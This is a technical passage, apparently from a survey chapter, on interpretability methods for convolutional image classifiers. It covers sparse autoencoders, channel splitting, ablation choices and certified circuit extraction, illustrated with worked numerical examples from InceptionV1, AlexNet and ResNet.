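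A single feature can also be spread over several channels. Layer 4c has a channel that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as evidence that the mixing is not just a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the network had already separated them. They suggested that the mixing saves channels, and that later layers can still recover both features as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. It leaves the analyst with dog channels that also respond to cars, and with no dedicated car channel to inspect. Some remedies address only one of these two problems.

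### Three features in two channels

A small example shows how a layer can hold more features than channels. Take two channels and three features whose directions are 120° apart:

```
             channel 1   channel 2
feature 1       1           0
feature 2      -0.5         0.87
feature 3      -0.5        -0.87
```

When one feature is active with strength 1, the channels take the values in its row, and when several are active, their rows add up. Channel values can be negative here, as they can before a ReLU. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each channel's value by the matching entry in that feature's row, adds the two products and applies a ReLU.

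If only feature 1 is active, the two channels have values (1, 0). The three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the channels have values (0.5, 0.87), the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The next layer gets the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, they cancel and the result is (0, 0, 0).

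This matters more when features are often active together. If each is active in 10% of images, independently of the others, about a tenth of the images with any active feature have more than one. If each is active in 1% of images, the share falls to about a hundredth. Real layers also have far more room for features than this one. A layer with n channels has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

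Channel 2 rises with feature 2, falls with feature 3 and does not change with feature 1. Someone who knew the three directions could describe the layer exactly, so most remedies try to recover them.

### Four ways to learn a dictionary

A layer's channel values at one position of the image form an activation vector x. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat the common methods as versions of one problem, which is to approximate every such vector as

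x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The directions d are the same for all images and form a dictionary. The codes z say how strongly each direction is present in x. The methods differ in what they allow:

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means | one code is 1 and the rest are 0 |
| Principal component analysis | all directions are at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative codes or directions |
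| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes the codes, few of which may be non-zero |

With k-means, a cat sitting on a car has to count as either a cat or a car. Principal component analysis can't recover the three directions in the example, because its directions must be at right angles to each other and two channels allow only two of those. NMF can't either, because two of the three directions contain negative numbers, which NMF doesn't allow.

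The previous section used NMF to group weights. CRAFT, a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, applies it to activations. Suppose two channels have the values (2, 1) at one position, (0, 3) at a second and (4, 5) at a third. NMF can build all three from the directions (2, 1) and (0, 3), because the third vector is twice the first direction plus the second. NMF works only on activations that are never negative, such as those after a ReLU.

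NMF also scales less well because its usual solver doesn't process the data in small batches. Fel and colleagues compared methods on four vision models, one of them convolutional. For a given number of active codes, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately than variants of NMF, but the older methods produced dictionaries that varied less from run to run.

The idea of building each natural image from a few elements of a large set predates its use on neural networks. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces it to 1990s work on sparse coding, which grew out of a debate in neuroscience about whether single cells or whole populations of cells carry information.

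### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder computes the codes as z = ReLU(Wx + b), and the decoder adds up the dictionary directions, weighted by the codes, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

loss = (average squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (average size of the codes)

The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second, an L1 penalty, favors using little of the dictionary. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them.

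In the 120° example, an encoder that reads with the three feature directions turns (0.5, 0.87) into the codes (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction has half the right strength. The codes (1, 1, 0) would reproduce the vector exactly, but no single-step encoder can get every combination of the three features right, so it loses some information even with a perfect dictionary.

The analyst has to choose the dictionary size as well as λ. Features have to share directions if the dictionary is too small, but many entries may never activate if it is large. A variant called the k-sparse or TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest codes, so k directly sets the number of active features.

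In a convolutional network, researchers must also choose which image positions to train the dictionary on. Neighbouring positions and plain backgrounds produce huge numbers of similar, weak activation vectors, so training on all of them would be wasteful. Researchers usually sample a few positions per image and favour those with strong activations. The dictionary then presumably describes backgrounds less well, which makes it less useful for checking whether a classifier relies on a background such as asphalt.

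### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers whose channels the OpenAI group had catalogued. The dictionaries had twice as many entries as channels in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in modules 3a and 3b. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, with probability proportional to activation size, and trained on 5 billion vectors in total.

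The most persuasive result involves the curve detectors in 3b, which researchers already understood well. These channels cover most orientations but leave gaps. Gorton tested the new features with the same kind of drawn curves that researchers had used on 3b:379. Some features closely matched known channels, while others responded to orientations in the gaps, which no single channel had covered. This is better evidence than a set of attractive new features would be, because researchers could tell from the gaps beforehand what a successful method should find.

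The autoencoder also found features in channels that had been hard to interpret. It split channel 44 of the second layer, which nobody had managed to categorise, into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. It split channel 3b:376, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

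Channel 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and that of each single-curve feature rose.

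Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples that seemed representative, though the paper doesn't defend this systematically. Repeating the work takes care because a widely used software version of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original. This difference changed the network's behaviour significantly until Gorton corrected it.

### Features spread across branches

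For modules 3a and 3b, Gorton first trained autoencoders on a single branch, the 3×3 branch in 3a and the 5×5 branch in 3b. This saved computation, and each feature was expected to sit in the branch with the most suitable filter size. A later autoencoder trained on all of 3b showed that many features did not fit this expectation. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, others had almost none there, and no feature lay entirely within it. The features from the single-branch autoencoder are still valid, but it misses features that only become visible when the branches are combined.

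Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features. Researchers call this branch specialisation, meaning that a branch hosts more of one kind of feature than its size would suggest. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, looked for it in layers 4a to 4e, where polysemantic channels had made it hard to study. The autoencoders covered whole layers, had dictionaries 16 times as large as the layer and kept 32 codes active. Bozoukov trained each on about a billion vectors, taking the ten strongest positions from each image. To prevent dead features, the encoder used the same weights as the decoder. (In one language model's dictionary of 34 million features, Bozoukov notes, only 12 million were alive.)

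In 4a, the 5×5 branch mostly contributed to features for complex geometric shapes. From 4b on, it contributed to animal features, first for animals in particular poses or parts of the image, then for particular species. The 1×1 branch of 4d contributed heavily to colour features. The study gives only some examples of such patterns.

Bozoukov also traced a small circuit from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b, through one animal feature in 4c, to features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in 4d. The evidence for this circuit is weaker. To find each link, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to its most similar feature. But removing a whole vector removes every feature at that position. The paper also describes the middle feature inconsistently, as a detector for animal faces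 in one passage and for animals near the bottom of the image in another. About 40% of this feature's weight lies in the 5×5 branch, which is a lot for a small branch, but most of the weight is elsewhere.

### Features that locate evidence but don't decide the class

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether such features affect a classifier's predictions. Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. An autoencoder expanded the 768 channels of the network's last stage to 8,192 features and accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

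Many features had a recognisable main theme, such as the struts between a biplane's wings or the windows of a business jet. But each of the eight that Sharma chose for closer study responded to more than one thing. For example, a feature for the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s also responded to areas around the engine.

Sharma then took the 50 patches that activated each of the eight features most. In one experiment, Sharma blurred the patch, or a block of 3×3 patches around it. In another, the image stayed the same and Sharma set the feature's code to zero:

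| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3×3 patches around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3×3 random patches | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring a landing gear removes all the information the network could get from it, while setting one code to zero removes a single direction and leaves other features that carry similar information. Sharma also concludes that the evidence for a class is distributed over many features. The comparison with random patches is weaker evidence than it looks, because some random patches may show sky. The last two rows matter more for circuit analysis because they suggest that an analyst will need groups of these features to explain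 a prediction, although eight features chosen by hand from one layer may not be typical.

### Splitting a channel by what drives it

If cats and cars both activate 4e:55, they probably do so through different channels in the previous layer. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) uses this to split a channel without training a dictionary. It takes the 100 images that activate the channel most and computes, for each image, how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to that activation. It measures contribution by gradient times input, using the previous layer's activations as the input instead of the pixels.

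They then sort the 100 lists of contributions into clusters with k-means. Suppose the previous layer has channels for eyes, headlights and edges. Two cat photographs might give the contributions (6, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 2), and two car photographs (0, 7, 1) and (0, 5, 1). The cat photographs form one cluster and the car photographs another, and each cluster defines a "virtual" channel. For a new photograph, the analyst computes the contributions and picks the closest cluster.

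In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, one channel split into a group for lipstick and a group for boars. Another split into two more closely related groups, white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. Dreyer and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that clusters the activations of the whole layer. On ResNet-101, their clusters were more coherent as measured by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. This may be because the activations of the whole layer also reflect things unrelated to the channel. For example, when a channel responds to vegetation on the horizon, a boat or an aeroplane in the picture changes the activations of the whole layer but has little effect on the contributions to that channel.

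The procedure doesn't change the network, so accuracy stays the same. But the analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and every new photograph requires a partial backward pass. The virtual channels also don't exist in the network, so the analyst can't optimise an image for one of them in the usual way.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve the last problem by rewriting the weights. Olah and colleagues had hoped that it might be possible to "unfold" a network in this way. The method replaces a channel with two copies, each without the connections specific to the other meaning. Connections that serve both meanings would then count twice, so a third channel holds only these and the network subtracts it:

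```
                   eyes   headlights   edges
original            2        1.5        0.5
cat copy            2        0          0.5
car copy            0        1.5        0.5
shared (subtract)   0        0          0.5
```

Adding the two copies and subtracting the shared channel gives back the original weights exactly, so the network's output doesn't change for any image as long as the ReLU comes after this sum.

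Hesse and colleagues consider a channel a candidate for splitting if it matters to two classes. They average the contributions from the previous layer over the images of each class, and treat the channel as polysemantic if the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 matters to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two averages have a similarity of 0.47.

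Across all the polysemantic channels found in that layer, images of the first class produced an average of 114% of the original activation in the matching copy and −9% in the other copy. For the second class, the figures were 125% and −21%. The shared channel contributed almost nothing. An image optimised for the clock copy of channel 1660 still showed faint cauliflower patterns, probably because the copies share some connections. The method needs class labels and handles only two meanings at a time. It may also work less well in early layers, whose features don't correspond to classes.

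*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It clusters the contributions with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically, then divides each of the channel's weights among the clusters so that the parts add up to the original weight. So far the method works only for fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions.

All three methods split one channel at a time. In the car circuit, they could separate "car" from "dog" within each dog channel in the layer after 4c, but the analyst would be left with several partial car detectors instead of one car feature. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that parts of different channels may encode the same concept. A dictionary can combine these parts because its directions span multiple channels.

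### The price of an approximate reconstruction

An analyst who reads circuits between autoencoder features is reading an approximation of the network. One way to measure the loss is to replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and see how accuracy changes. Bağcı and colleagues did this for DINOv2, a vision transformer, and also scored how similar the images that activate each feature are:

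| Representation | Coherence of top images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| Semi-NMF (allows negative directions) | 51.2 | 78.3% |
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | 19.3 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder (learned thresholds) | 22.6 | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 82.2% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder (picks features one by one) | 56.9 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% |

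The JumpReLU autoencoder lost almost nothing, but its features were less coherent than the units it started from. The more coherent autoencoders lost between one and three percentage points. The researchers who reported these figures invented a competing method. The L1 penalty did worse than the original units in both columns, which may be due more to the training settings than to the approach. Three vision-language models that judged coherence separately ranked semi-NMF first and DUNE second.

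Even when the drop is only two points, the lost part of the activations may not be random noise. If the reconstruction consistently leaves out a weak feature, every circuit through that feature disappears from the analysis. Sharma dealt with a related problem by comparing each edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so that the autoencoder's own errors weren't counted as effects of the feature.

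### Whether a second run finds the same features

Training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders with the same settings and data can end up with different dictionaries. To measure the difference, Fel and colleagues pair the directions of two dictionaries so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. For TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2, this average was about 0.5. It could mean that half of the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new, which is how they interpret it as a first approximation, or that every direction has a match 60° away, in which case no concept reappears intact. Among the concepts for "rabbit", the second most important one in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest counterpart in another.

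Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder, which requires each direction to be, or stay close to, a weighted average of real activation vectors. They reported that this made dictionaries much more stable without reducing reconstruction accuracy.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute this explanation. All the archetypal runs had started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. When they trained dictionaries on a small language model's activations from different random starting points, two archetypal dictionaries were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million training vectors (0 means identical), while two ordinary TopK dictionaries were only 0.17 apart. They also point out that activations share a nonzero average, which makes unrelated directions look alike. Cluster centres of DINOv2's activations had an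 average similarity of 0.30 to one another, which fell to zero once they subtracted the mean.

The disagreement extends to ordinary autoencoders. Brzozowski and Chung cite one study in which TopK dictionaries depended more on the random start than L1 dictionaries, and another that found the opposite. Differences in the number of dead features may partly explain the conflict. A companion paper, *Aligned Training* (2026), describes a change to the encoder that made dictionaries from different random starts more similar, again on a language model.

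These numbers come from transformers and may not carry over to InceptionV1. Instability between training runs wouldn't change the result for Gorton's curve features, which passed a direct test with drawn curves. But it would undermine a claim to have listed all the features in a layer, or a circuit diagram whose parts appear in only one run. Training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur is a sensible precaution.

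### What the sparsity setting decides

In Gorton's experiment with 3b:359, the suspicious double-curve feature shrank as λ rose. This is encouraging, but the penalty might have produced the same result whether or not the network treats the two curves separately. Suppose a left-hand curve activates channels A and C with strength 1 each, and a right-hand curve activates B and C, where C is the double-curve channel. If the dictionary has one direction per channel, a left-hand curve needs two codes of 1, and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. With one direction for A and C together and another for B and C, a left-hand curve needs a single code of √2 ≈ 1.4. A higher λ therefore favours the second dictionary, which has no double-curve feature.

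The same arithmetic can also favor merging features. If a layer has separate channels for wheels and car windows, and the two nearly always fire together, the penalty is 2 for separate directions and 1.4 for a combined "car" direction. With a strong penalty, an analyst might conclude that the layer has a car feature when the network represents wheels and windows separately. Dictionary size also affects how features are divided, because a larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions. The split of 3b:376 into general and furry boundaries may reflect two features in the network, or a single feature that the dictionary had enough spare entries to split into two cases.

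No setting produces the "true" features, so it helps to compare several, as Gorton did, and to test the results in other ways. For example, if two features are separate in the network, later layers should use them differently, and this prediction doesn't depend on λ.

### Do people find directions easier to understand than channels?

Much of the evidence above comes from automated evaluation or from the judgement of the researcher who trained the dictionary. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP and left human feedback for future work. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automatic interpretability score and a method for finding interpretable directions, and emphasises that researchers should validate such scores against large experiments with people.

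As described earlier, Colin and colleagues showed people autoencoder features from six vision transformers, but they compared the models with one another, which doesn't show whether the features are easier to understand than the original channels. The advantage of compact features in the study is also uncertain. Across the six models, it was statistically significant for only one of three measures, how well people's descriptions agreed (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.88, against 0.64 and 0.52 for the other two).

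A fair comparison would show people randomly sampled channels and directions from the same layer. A dictionary eight times as large as its layer offers many more chances to find a striking example, so comparing its best features with average channels would favour the dictionary. As with single channels, the test images should come from every activation level.

### Channels that should stay whole

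Not every channel that responds strongly to several kinds of input needs splitting. The dog-head channel from the previous section responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which reach it through separate pathways. If PURE is set to find two clusters, it might well return these two, yet the channel has one meaning, a dog head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call such channels multifaceted and reserve "polysemantic" for channels whose inputs are unrelated. The scale-invariant channels that Longon found in ResNet18 raise the same difficulty, since large and small cylinders may also activate them through different inputs.

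The method of Hesse and colleagues avoids some of these mistakes because it compares classes, and beagles facing left and right are in the same class. It could still wrongly split a wheel detector that uses different parts to recognise car wheels and pram wheels.

Differences in the inputs therefore can't settle whether a channel has one meaning or several, but the way later layers use its output may help. A channel passes on a single number, which is the same whether a cat or a car produced it. To distinguish the two, later layers have to combine that number with evidence from other channels. For 4e:55, an analyst would look for later cat channels that receive a positive weight from it and negative weights from channels that respond only to cars. For the dog-head channel, later layers should show little sign of separating left from right.

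## Extracting the subnetwork behind a class and testing it

An analyst who reads weights or splits channels has to pick a channel to begin with. To explain why InceptionV1 gives a photograph a high score for "car", they would first need to know which of its channels matter for cars. Automatic circuit extraction finds these channels from a set of images. Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose a concept dataset, which is a set of images that defines the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of cars.
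2. Score every channel, or every connection between channels, by how much it matters on those images.
3. Keep the highest-scoring part, such as the top 10% of each layer.
4. Ablate the rest by replacing its activations with zero, an average or values from another image.
5. Run the ablated network and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

Different kinds of score can rank the same channels very differently. Suppose that on photographs of cars, a road channel has an average activation of 8, a sky channel 6 and a wheel channel 5, and that the gradients of the "car" score with respect to them are 0.1, 0 and 1. The wheel channel ranks last by activation but first by relevance, computed here as activation times gradient, which is 5 for wheel, 0.8 for road and 0 for sky. A third kind of score ranks the channels within each image and combines the ranks, so that a few images with extreme values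 can't dominate the result.

### Circuits for a single channel

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* applies these steps to one channel instead of a class. The researchers remove individual kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another, so that an analyst can draw what remains as a diagram. If a is what a kernel contributes at one position and f is the target channel's activation, the kernel's score is

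score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

They extracted circuits for 60 channels in each of five networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. To test a circuit, they measured the correlation between the channel's original activations and its activations in the pruned network. The pruning score and two similar gradient-based scores performed about equally well, and all three beat a score based on weight size. A kernel with large weights may matter a lot to the network as a whole but very little to the target channel.

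In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer kernels, all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original activations when half of their kernels remained. With fewer kernels, the channels differed widely, and some still worked with 0.1% of them. Channel 56 in AlexNet's third layer normally depends on 12,864 kernels, but a circuit of 13 produced activations that were highly correlated with the originals. The circuit's diagram shows that the channel mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the channel's feature visualisation suggests something much more complex.

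Correlation is a lenient test. If every activation in the pruned network were a tenth of its original size, the correlation would still be 1, but the next layer would receive much smaller inputs. The researchers also tested the circuits on the same 2,000 photographs they had used to score the kernels.

The choice of images can matter as much as the method. One channel in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. When the researchers pruned the network to preserve only the response to terriers, the response to cylinders broke down before the response to terriers did, and the reverse happened with cylinders. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers split the photographs into two random halves, each containing both subjects, and the resulting circuits were nearly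 the same. This is good evidence that the channel responds to two separate features, because pruning to preserve a shared feature would have preserved both responses.

A channel with a single meaning can also give different circuits for different images. For a detector of concentric circles, the researchers extracted two circuits, each from an arc at a different angle. Each circuit still responded to arcs of many sizes, but only near its own angle, and the two shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Anyone comparing circuits therefore also has to compare the images used to extract them.

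### Tracing connections from layer to layer

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, look for circuits that span several layers and represent an intermediate concept, which need not be one of the network's classes. For a channel m and a channel n in the next layer, they compute

attribution = |activation of m| × (gradient of n's overall activation with respect to m)

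and average it over the concept images. The method starts with a fixed number of channels per layer. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the channels with the highest total attribution to those already chosen in the neighbouring layer, until the selection stops changing. Because the attribution keeps the gradient's sign, the method favours channels that excite later ones and may leave out inhibition, which was essential to the dog-head circuit.

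With 100 photographs of cars and five channels per layer, the method recovered all four channels of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1. These are a car detector in layer 4c and the wheel, window and car-body detectors in layer 4b that feed into it. The method also found other channels that respond to cars.

Matching a circuit found by hand is weak evidence if that circuit was incomplete, so Rajaram and colleagues built a task in which they knew the intermediate concepts. Each image in their CatFish dataset shows two small ImageNet pictures on a plain background, and its class is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 20 such classes made from ten ImageNet classes, then used 25 images to extract a circuit for each single concept.

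To disable a circuit, they set its channels in one layer to zero and recomputed the next layer. They then restored that layer's channels outside the circuit to their original values. This blocks the signal passing from one part of the circuit to the next and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Disabling randomly chosen channels, or those with the largest weights, hardly affected accuracy. Disabling the most active channels lowered accuracy on classes that contained the concept, and disabling the traced circuits lowered it much more. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly. When Olah and colleagues read weights by hand, they started from a channel they already knew detected cars, so the poor result for large weights doesn't discredit that approach.

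With the sports car circuit disabled, the network assigned pictures of a sports car and a loafer about equally to all the classes that contain a loafer. This is the most informative result because it shows that the network lost one concept and kept the other, which a general loss of accuracy could not have shown. This is easier to show with CatFish images than with ordinary photographs, because the two concepts in a CatFish image never overlap and have no shared background.

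Rajaram and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if someone writes "green traffic light" across the picture. They extracted a circuit for written text from 50 images and disabled it. In one layer, removing 6% of the connections raised accuracy on such pictures from 3% to 87%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the edited model could still tell the lights apart.

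Both methods treat whole channels as features. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use directions instead. They cut each image into segments that have similar activations at a given layer and run each segment through the network with the rest of the image blank. They group the resulting activations by k-means and treat each group as a concept. This requires only images of the class, with no labelled concepts.

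To connect a concept in an earlier layer to one in a later layer, a linear classifier is trained to separate the earlier concept's segments from random images. This gives a direction in the earlier layer. The connection's strength depends on whether moving along that direction brings the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept's group.

For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, the resulting graph includes a concept for a wheel on the road, built from one concept for wheels and another for asphalt. In the last layer, concepts for tow trucks and for their surroundings both strongly influence the class score. Such a graph could help an analyst who suspects that a classifier relies on asphalt, but it can't confirm the suspicion, because its connections come from gradients and don't show what would happen if the asphalt concept were missing altogether.

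### What to put in place of a removed channel

Removing a channel means replacing its value, and different replacements can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a later channel computes ReLU(A − B). On the image being tested, A = 5 and B = 4, so the output is 1. B's average over the dataset is also 4, and on two other images B is 2 and 6.

| Replacement for B | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
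| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 1 |
| Other images | 2 or 6 | 3 or 0 |

B appears to matter a lot under zero ablation, but not at all when it is replaced with its average, because B already has its average value on this image. Replacing B with its values from other images shows that the output depends on B and how much the output can vary. The average output across these replacements is 1.5, which differs from the output for the average B because of the ReLU.

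The most realistic replacement value depends on the channel. The curve detector 3b:379 is rarely active, so its value after the ReLU is usually zero. Replacing its whole grid with the average would make it respond weakly everywhere, which no ordinary photograph does. Zero is unrealistic for a channel that is nearly always active, because later layers have rarely received a zero from it. Even if zero is normal for each channel separately, setting thousands to zero together puts the network in a state it never reached during training.

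Resampled ablation replaces activations with those from another image, which avoids strange activations but brings in that image's content. Rajaram and colleagues used a photograph of a banana to test their car circuit this way in the ordinary InceptionV1. Replacing the traced circuit's activations changed the class probabilities for sports cars more than replacing those of circuits chosen by weights, by relevance to the class score or at random. But the replacement adds evidence for a banana as well as removing evidence for a car, so part of the change may come from the banana.

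Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a more closely matched image for vision transformers. They cut out the object and use another model to fill the gap, so the replacement activations come from the same scene without the object. This isolates the evidence the object provides very well. For the street photograph, however, it would hide the classifier's use of asphalt, because the road is in both versions and an asphalt channel would have nearly the same value in each. Testing for reliance on the background requires replacement images in which the background changes.

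### Sufficient and necessary circuits

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it preserves that behaviour when the analyst removes everything else, and necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. In the results above, the pruned AlexNet channels were sufficient for their activations, while the CatFish experiments tested necessity.

The tests can disagree. Suppose a wheel channel and an asphalt channel each add 3 to the "car" score, and the only competing class is "truck", whose score stays fixed:

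| Score for "truck" | Keep only the wheel channel | Remove only the wheel channel | Wheel channel is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | car wins, 3 to 2 | car wins, 3 to 2 | sufficient, not necessary |
| 4 | truck wins, 4 to 3 | truck wins, 4 to 3 | necessary, not sufficient |

The network computes the car score the same way in both rows. An analyst who tests only sufficiency could conclude from the first row that the network recognises cars by their wheels, although the asphalt contributes just as much.

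Running both tests is better, but it doesn't always identify the mechanism. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network that makes this clear. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts. The output combines all six by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
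| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the network's output always equals x₂. The circuit {v₁} gives this output by itself. So does {v₂, v₄}, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and so does {v₃, v₅}. All three are sufficient, and they share no parts. Each is also necessary, because without it the remaining parts always combine to 0. The full network uses all three at once, but ablating a single circuit would not reveal this.

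The same network shows why the smallest circuit is hard to find. A common approach removes one part at a time for as long as the output stays correct. It can get stuck at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, where removing any single part changes the output, even though removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave v₁, which alone keeps the output correct.

### How much of the network a class needs

A circuit of 13 kernels is small enough to read, but circuits for whole classes are much larger. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. They scored the weights by activation times gradient and removed the lowest-scoring ones until accuracy dropped below a threshold.

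The test takes one class's score from the pruned network and the other 999 from the full network, so the class still has to outscore its usual competitors. It also subtracts false alarms, meaning images that the circuit wrongly assigns to its class. On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network.

The circuits kept roughly half of the weights (average sparsity 45.3%), which makes them no easier to understand than the original network. Allowing a larger loss in accuracy would have produced smaller circuits. Most pairs of classes had very similar circuits, though some were quite distinct, so the circuits are more useful for finding which classes share processing than for explaining a single prediction.

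### Certified circuits: voting on random subsets

Replacing a few of the car photographs with other car photographs may change the extracted circuit. Some of its channels would then depend on which photographs happened to be chosen first. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running an existing extraction method many times on random subsets of the images.

Each run deletes each image independently with probability p_del. In the experiments on image classifiers, p_del is 0.6, so a set of 50 images shrinks to about 20. The method repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often each channel makes it into the circuit. A channel is *certified in* if the true share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, usually 0.95, and *certified out* if the share that exclude it exceeds τ. Otherwise the method *abstains* and leaves the channel out of the final circuit.

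| Runs that include the channel | Decision |
|---|---|
| 990 of 1,000 | certified in |
| 960 of 1,000 | abstain |
| 700 of 1,000 | abstain |
| 5 of 1,000 | certified out |

The second channel fails even though 96% is above the threshold, because 1,000 runs are only a sample and its true share could easily be below 95%. The method uses a statistical test with a correction for the number of channels, which limits the chance of even one wrong certification to 0.1%.

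Anani and colleagues run the extraction 1,000 times, but they compute each channel's score on a given image only once and reuse it, because it is the same in every subset. For ResNet-101, a certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary one.

### How many edits the certificate covers

The certificate has a radius r, which is the number of images that someone may add, delete or replace. A short argument gives its size. If a random subset happens to omit all r edited images, it looks the same as a subset of the original dataset. This happens with probability p_del^r, so the edits can change a channel's share of votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. A share above τ stays above one half as long as

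τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5

and solving for the largest whole number r gives

r = floor(log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del)

For τ = 0.95, the numerator is log 0.55:

| p_del | Average number of images kept out of 50 | log 0.55 / log p_del | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.67 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 59.5 | 59 |

With p_del = 0.9, five edits can lower a share of 95% by at most 41 percentage points (1 − 0.9⁵), to 54%. A sixth could lower it to 48%, so the radius is 5. With p_del = 0.5, a single edit could lower the share to 45%, so there is no guarantee.

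A larger radius therefore requires deleting more images, but the extraction method needs enough images to work. With 50 images per class, the circuits for ResNet-101 became noticeably worse at radii of 11 and 59. With 1,000 images, circuits with a radius of 59 beat ordinary ones on every test set. The main results use 50 images and a radius of 1, which covers a change to a single image.

The paper's theorem is stronger than its proof supports. It states that a certified channel gets the same decision on any edited dataset within the radius, and the introduction describes the whole circuit as unchanged. The proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. A channel whose share of the votes falls from 95% to 54% still has a majority but no longer passes the threshold, so running the method on the edited images would drop it from the circuit. A channel on which the method had abstained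 could also enter the circuit.

### Results on ResNet-101

Anani and colleagues extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, choosing each circuit's channels from the 3,840 at the outputs of ResNet-101's four main stages. To test a circuit, they set all other channels at those points to zero and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class. They repeated the test with the same circuits on four shifted test sets. OOD-CV has objects in unusual poses, weather and surroundings, and includes only six of the classes. ImageNet-A has unmodified photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, the part of ImageNet-C they used has blurred pictures, and ImageNet-O has objects that don't belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

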